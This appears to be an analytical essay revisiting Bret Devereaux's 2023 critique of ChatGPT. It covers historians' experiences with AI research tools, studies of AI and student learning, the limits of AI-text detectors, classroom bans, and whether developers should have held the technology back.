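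In *The Presence of Absence* (2026), the historian Lorna Waddington describes a more mixed experience of asking ChatGPT about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book from 1938. It named the book's publisher, Julius Streicher, as the author, but in the same session it correctly pointed her to a mention of the book in Goebbels's diary. In a later session, it denied that Goebbels had ever mentioned the book. In a third, it linked to a "scholarly resource" that was really a neo-Nazi edition. Waddington caught these errors only because she already knew the material, and she remarks that the failures are visible "only to the people who least need the tool".

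The technology has also led Waddington to Japanese foreign ministry records she hadn't known about, and she considers it a remarkable starting point for verification, whereas Devereaux found the ChatGPT of 2023 useless for research. But it gave her the real diary entry and the false denial in the same confident tone, and Devereaux had made the same complaint about ChatGPT's right and wrong answers.

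A model makes different errors when a historian gives it the documents to read. Jesús Sanjurjo has spent a year using one to read nineteenth-century logbooks from the royal prison in Havana. In *The Machine's Silences*, Sanjurjo (2026) reports that the model reads the handwriting quickly and mostly accurately, but that it typically errs by leaving something out, such as a note in the margin, a second offence or the line that records a prisoner's death. A reader can catch an invented detail by looking it up, but has to go back to the page to notice an omission. Checking that every cited source exists would have exposed McDaniel's three articles, but it would not reveal these omissions.

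### The sketchbook of 1808

The best evidence against Devereaux's claim that such programs can't do research comes from Mark Humphries, a historian at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada. He had spent many hours over several years trying to identify the artist of an anonymous sketchbook owned by Yale's Beinecke Library. The sketchbook comes from an 1808 journey from Montreal to Fort William, on Lake Superior. It has 84 pages, 34 of them with pictures, and only three of the pictures are dated. Humphries (2026) reports in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* that he gave the problem to OpenAI's new model with very little instruction, expecting it to fail, and that it produced a name after 22 minutes.

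The name was Louis-Guy-Charles-Guillaume de Rohan-Chabot, a French viscount who had served in the British army. According to Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026), the model found an entry in the diary of Joseph Frobisher, a Montreal fur trader, that recorded Chabot leaving for the interior on 6 June 1808, which matched the dates in the sketchbook. It then found a reference to Chabot's own travel diary, which survives on microfilm, in a footnote to a 2014 doctoral thesis. Humphries ordered copies. The handwriting matched, and in the entry for 18 June Chabot had written "I made a sketch" and described the same view of Fort St Joseph that appears in the book.

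The model did much of what Devereaux thought only a person could do. It compared the pictures with other records, drew a conclusion that wasn't in any of them, and identified a document that could prove it right or wrong. Humphries still had to order the diary and compare it with the sketchbook. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 also arrived at Chabot, in about 35 minutes, but it didn't find the diary, so its answer remained a good guess.

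The model was weakest at writing, the one thing Devereaux had granted ChatGPT. Humphries complains that GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes writes in riddles that look wrong at first but turn out to be technically correct, although he found the underlying work sound. In an earlier task, the model had corrected an 8,002-row transcription of an old account book against 353 images, using the book's own sums to find mistakes. In Devereaux's terms, it had the thought but put it in a poor box. Humphries won't use AI for his own writing, he told Business Insider in an interview that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *历史学家用AI查明200年匿名素描本作者，称AI仍有局限、自己对它很矛盾* (2026).

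Some historians replied that a person could have done the same work. Abe Zettek and Shawn Patterson already had, while working on an exhibition at Fort William Historical Park. They had identified Chabot two years earlier, and Zettek later found the diary too, but they hadn't put their findings online. In his original post, Humphries thought it unlikely that a human could replicate what the model did. In the interview, he agreed that a person could have done it, but said that the sources mention hundreds of names and that nobody was likely to spend years checking them all.

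Humphries (2026), in *The Implications of Fast History*, credits them and uses their work to answer another objection, that identifying an artist isn't typical of what historians do. He points out that professional historians had worked on the same problem in much the same way. He adds that mathematicians and programmers had also dismissed AI's early successes as untypical, and that AI then solved harder problems too.

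His answer shows that some historians do this kind of work, but not that it is typical of historians. The museum's finding strengthens his case because two separate investigations identified the same man. The earlier result wasn't online, so the model had no published answer to copy.

Devereaux claimed that ChatGPT could only remix existing writing. He had defined analysis as reaching a conclusion nobody had considered, or solving a problem that was new to the solver. Unsolved ciphers are a good test of his claim, because there is no solution to remix until somebody breaks the code. The Straits Times' *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decode, in six hours, a message written on Napoleon's orders in 1809. The message had gone unsolved for more than 200 years.

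A much bigger example comes from mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's model Claude. The argument is new, and a computer has confirmed that it is correct by checking every step in the language Lean.

All three problems have answers that somebody can check. Benjamin Breen, a historian who has tried recent models on unsolved historical questions, thinks this is a large part of why the models do well. Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, says they suit problems that experts have already identified, where the evidence is digitized and accessible and a proposed solution can be clearly proved or disproved. He expects historians who work with these models to advance interpretation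 as well as knowledge, which he didn't think possible a year earlier.

The sketchbook met nearly all of these conditions, except that a diary was on microfilm. The dispute between Luttwak and Isaac is harder to settle that way. A program with web search could find Potter's review and report that one book rebuts the other. But deciding whether the Romans had a grand strategy means judging scattered evidence, and no single diary entry is likely to confirm the answer.

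## Can classrooms shut the technology out, and should its makers have held it back?

Devereaux admits that some of his objections to ChatGPT as a writer don't apply in the classroom. A class essay doesn't have to be original. All the students answer the same question from similar sources, and the question is often about people so famous that ChatGPT can put together a workable response. He therefore uses the last parts of the essay to argue that students lose something by using the program even when its text would pass, and that teachers can keep it out.

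### What a teaching essay is for

Devereaux gives three purposes for a teaching essay. The first and least important is to make students think about a particular topic. In his survey of ancient history, for example, he sometimes asks why people call Alexander "great" and whether those reasons are sound. Few students will need the details of Alexander's life later, and those who do can look them up.

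Essays also give students practice in a particular form of writing. Devereaux has replaced the usual three-to-five-page paper with a think piece of about 1,000 words, and the short paper with an op-ed of 700 to 800 words, because people write in these forms outside universities. But many of his students will never write another formal essay, so he cares most about teaching them to have a thought and support it. Most graduates will have to observe something, reach a conclusion and convince a boss or a customer of it, even if only in an email.

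Devereaux compares the essay assignment to forging nails. The teacher inspects the nails and explains their defects so that students learn to forge nails, and then other things like them. The teacher doesn't want the nails themselves, and the first ones will be bad anyway. A student who hands in an essay written by ChatGPT skips the practice and wastes the teacher's comments.

That argument holds however good the machine's nails are. Devereaux's second argument gets weaker as the programs improve. The spinning jenny made most training in hand spinning pointless, but he says ChatGPT can't do the core tasks of an essay, so people still need to learn them.

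Several ACOUP readers doubted that students come to university to learn the skills essays are meant to teach. One described courses where stringing together loosely related paragraphs reliably earned a B+, and another wrote that colleges sell the degree. Devereaux's comparison of essay writing to forging nails explains what a student loses by cheating, but a student who only wants the certificate may not mind the loss.

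An experiment in mathematics supports Devereaux on the loss of learning. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave practice problems to about 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. One group could use a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, another used a version set up as a tutor to guide them through the reasoning, and a control group had no AI. During practice, the plain-chatbot group's grades were 48 per cent higher than the control group's, and the tutor group's were 127 per cent higher. The researchers then tested all the students without AI. The plain-chatbot group's grades were 17 per cent lower than the control group's, while the tutor group did about as well as the control group.

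The plain chatbot improved students' practice work but left them less able to do the work themselves. The tutor avoided most of this harm, which suggests that the ready-made answers caused the problem, rather than AI as such. But even the tutor's huge gain in practice didn't carry over to the exam, so good assisted work is poor evidence of learning.

Essays differ from mathematics problems, and a student may learn something from editing a chatbot's draft. In a FutureEd interview about the working paper *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), Rismanchian feared that the same "cognitive surrender" might be happening in writing. The worry is reasonable, but the Turkish experiment can't confirm it.

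### Teaching the tool

Many people told Devereaux that he should train students to use ChatGPT well. He objects that if students write an outline and ChatGPT turns it into prose, they get no practice in communicating, and the program writes poor paragraphs. If ChatGPT supplies a draft to edit or an outline to fill in, they hand over the thinking, which he thinks they most need to practise. He adds that ChatGPT is a bad research tool because it makes up sources.

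People often compare this to learning arithmetic without a calculator. According to *What Happened When I Tried to Replace Myself with ChatGPT*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called ChatGPT "a calculator for words". Devereaux replies in a footnote that a calculator can at least do basic maths, but ChatGPT can't think for you. He adds that he found arithmetic hard as a child and is glad he learned it, because he can now work out a tip or compare the prices of soda packs in his head.

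The first half of that reply is less convincing now that AI models do historical research, but the second half has held up better. Hamsa Bastani, one of the researchers on the Turkish experiment, told Knowledge at Wharton that people who rely on these tools too early may never build the skills they need to use them effectively. If so, even a teacher who only wants students to use AI well has a reason to make them work without it first. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), by contrast, argues that students will have these models all their lives, so teachers should let them write at home and then have them come in to talk about the essay.

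The ACOUP readers who defended ChatGPT were mostly thinking of work. One used it on technical documents, pasting in a complete paragraph, asking for a more readable version and checking the result. This reader called it "autocorrect" rather than "autoinsight" and compared it to a power saw, arguing that a carpenter should know how to use a hand saw but that one who refused power tools would fit in at few workplaces. The same reader thought ChatGPT would especially help scientists and engineers who aren't native English speakers, and people with diagnosable writing difficulties. Another reader, who spent much of the working day rewriting colleagues' documents, knew experts who could explain anything in person but wrote badly despite regular practice.

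Others were unconvinced. An engineer pointed out that people who write badly have trouble noticing when ChatGPT has made their meaning less clear. A reader in toxicology said that bad scientific papers usually fail to show how their evidence fits together, which polishing the prose will not fix.

Little of this contradicts Devereaux, as the reader with the power saw acknowledged, because an engineering firm does want the finished work. The hard case is a student who has the thought and the evidence but struggles with English. Having a chatbot polish that student's sentences would leave intact most or all of the purpose Devereaux ranks highest. He would still count it as cheating, since honour codes forbid unauthorized help with any part of an assignment, but a teacher could authorize it.

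### Can a good assignment defeat a chatbot?

Devereaux says if ChatGPT can write a decent essay for a history assignment, the assignment is probably badly designed. A good assignment requires proper citations, specific evidence and a clear thesis. He thought ChatGPT's attempts at one would need so much editing that cheating would hardly be worth the effort.

The political scientist Corey Robin had expected students to struggle to answer his assignments with AI. But when he asked his 15-year-old daughter to try, her essays became "more specific, more pointed" as she refined her prompts, according to Underwood (2023), in *We can save what matters about writing at a price*. By July 2023, five months after Devereaux's essay, Robin was planning to use in-class exams.

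Three years later, cheating took much less skill. In *No more muddling through*, Mark Humphries, the historian who tried AI on the 1808 sketchbook, describes giving Anthropic's Fable 5 an old assignment from his First World War course and essentially telling it to "complete the assignment". He also supplied six of his books and some articles, and limited the model's web research to sources that permit automated access.

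The model chose shell shock in the Canadian forces as its topic because Humphries's books covered it best. One copy of the model took notes on the books while another searched the web for sources. The model then wrote a research paper. Humphries checked the block quotations and some of the page references and found them all correct. He found the writing dull and the findings predictable but judged it "an A to A+ paper". A year earlier, he says, the best models couldn't cite page numbers even when he gave them the PDFs.

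This was one paper, and the marker knew who had written it and had supplied his own books. But the paper had the citations and specific evidence that Devereaux thought would protect an assignment.

Some teachers still rely on material that a chatbot can't find. A history teacher writing for the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) requires students to use important terms from the lectures. Sand does much the same with his paragraph from the wartime diary. These assignments catch a lazy cheat, but a student can paste the paragraph or the lecture notes into the prompt.

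### Catching it

Devereaux thought ChatGPT's work was "pretty easy to spot". A marker could check whether the cited sources exist, look for obscure people confused with famous namesakes, and notice glaring factual errors. He also pointed out that inventing a source is academic dishonesty whoever does it, so the teacher needn't prove that a machine wrote the paper. A student who had made honest mistakes could show where each wrong fact came from. All of this was sensible in February 2023, but it depends on the program making mistakes that students don't.

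In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) secretly submitted answers written entirely by AI to the exams for five undergraduate psychology modules at the University of Reading, covering all years of the degree. Markers missed 94 per cent of the AI answers and gave them grades that averaged half a grade boundary above those of real students. The trial isn't an exact test of Devereaux's claim, because he was discussing history papers with sources to check and assumed a marker who knew what to look for. Still, it shows that ordinary marking can miss most AI-written work. Teachers who believe they can always spot such work never learn about the essays that fooled them.

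False accusations are the other danger. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) quotes a student on Reddit whose teacher had asked ChatGPT whether it wrote the student's essay. ChatGPT answered yes, and the student had to explain to teachers and school board members how AI works. Another student boasted of getting about three ChatGPT essays past a teacher. Anonymous posts can't show how common either experience is. But Humphries says all the students he has talked to about AI worry about false accusations, because they know how hard it is to prove they didn't use it.

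Devereaux expected detection software to improve, since developers don't want to train models on machine-written text and search companies want to exclude it from results. Detectors were poor at the time. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tried seven of them on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 per cent as machine-written, as *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the essays looked more human to the detectors, and the rate fell to 11.6 per cent.

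Detectors have improved since then, at least for text that a model wrote in full. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, very rarely flagged essays from before ChatGPT's release as AI-written. But GPTZero's false alarm rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted essays it labelled "mixed" and accepted less confident verdicts. This is a serious limitation because a ban like Devereaux's also covers partial help.

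Small error rates also add up. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one honest essay in 200 and a student hands in 40 essays over a degree. If the errors are independent, the student has an 18 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. But the errors may instead fall repeatedly on people who write in a certain way. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing and found that the editing changed detectors' scores, although the author and content stayed the same. The change was large enough to matter in practice for 7 of the 13 detectors.

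Devereaux was also too hopeful about the developers' motives. OpenAI released its own detectors but later withdrew them as accuracy problems persisted, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) describes a growing market for software that disguises AI text. A detector's result can be a reason to talk to a student, but it is weak evidence for punishment.

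### Banning it

Devereaux argues that teachers can exclude a disruptive technology from their classrooms, even though companies in a free market can't simply shut it out. He already bans laptops for note-taking because research suggests that they lower performance, though he exempts students who need them because of a disability. He would ban firecrackers or a live jazz band for the same reason.

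But a teacher can see a laptop or hear a jazz band, and can't see whether students use ChatGPT at home, where they write most essays. Devereaux defended the ban by saying that detection was easy and that good assignments were hard to fake. Without easy detection and assignments that are hard to fake, a teacher may still forbid ChatGPT, as he rightly says, but can enforce the ban only in the classroom. His most durable practical advice has turned out to be in a footnote, where he says that in-class essays remove "the entire problem" for courses taught in person.

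In-class writing has drawbacks, though. Humphries says he would have hated history if he had had to write his papers in class, because he loved spending hours in the library following the sources. Some of his students resent having to do all their work by hand. The teacher writing for the AAUP rejects pencil and paper because so much revision consists of cutting and pasting. An hour-long exam can test whether a student can argue, but it leaves little time for finding evidence, which is a large part of what a research paper teaches.

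Historians disagree about what to do with the research paper. Humphries considers it dead as a way of grading students. A historian at the University of Puget Sound, writing for the American Historical Association (2026), says it isn't dead yet, and the department there still expects one from every history major. Humphries wants teachers to watch students frame a problem, weigh evidence and build an argument in seminars, in conversation and over several drafts, whether or not the students use AI. This fits Devereaux's main purpose well, since he says people can also deliver a supported thought by speaking.

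Conversations would be expensive, however, because they need smaller classes and more teaching hours. Part of the appeal of written papers is that teachers can take them home, "read a few, put them aside" and finish later, in the words of Joe Cruz, whom Krause quotes in *I'm a College Professor Too; I'll Take Joe Cruz's Bait*. Devereaux had already warned that overworked teaching assistants and part-time lecturers wouldn't have time to read closely enough to catch machine-written papers, but he thought universities could afford to fix that, given what students pay.

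### The appeal to developers

Devereaux ends by asking the people who build chatbots to think harder about the consequences. He thinks it is always laudable to discover what is possible, but not always to do it. For example, he writes that nobody should use sarin gas, or set off 2,000 nuclear bombs to find out whether they would cause a nuclear winter. He asks whether ChatGPT will improve society or fill the internet with junk, and whether it is a tool for learning or merely disrupts "the market in cheating".

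Devereaux attacks the common excuse that someone will build a technology anyway, so its makers might as well be first. He calls this self-serving, because the people who say it hope to become rich or famous. He also calls it a suicidal rule for a species that can already make its only biosphere uninhabitable with radiation.

A developer could answer that the excuse may be true. If several companies can build a chatbot and one holds back, the public gets much the same product a few months later, perhaps from a less careful company, and the one that held back loses its influence over what happens. Devereaux's objection doesn't refute this, because he is judging what happens when every company acts on the excuse, while the developer is asking what one company can change. Both can be right, since each company may achieve little by stopping alone even if all of them together produce a result that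 none of them wanted.

The excuse that release was inevitable is weaker for whoever goes first. Rivals learn from a successful release that a product is possible and profitable, so the release helps create the competition that supposedly made it inevitable. Even a short delay can be useful if others use the time to prepare, and schools had no time to prepare before ChatGPT arrived in the middle of an academic year.

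Getting every company to hold back takes organization, which Devereaux doesn't discuss. In his own examples of nuclear testing and chemical weapons, governments imposed restraint largely through treaties, with ways of checking that others complied, rather than relying on each scientist's conscience. He proposes no law, agreement or regulator, and he doesn't explain who should decide that a program is too harmful to release or what to do about developers in other countries. He doesn't even say outright that OpenAI should have held ChatGPT back. Sarin is an easy case because it has almost no good use, but Devereaux grants that machine learning has some. Developers who followed his principle would therefore have to weigh the harm, and he doesn't say how much is too much.

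The harms Devereaux fears from ChatGPT are junk text and cheating. He doesn't argue for or against the view that advanced AI could destroy humanity. When he writes about a species able to destroy itself, he means with nuclear weapons.
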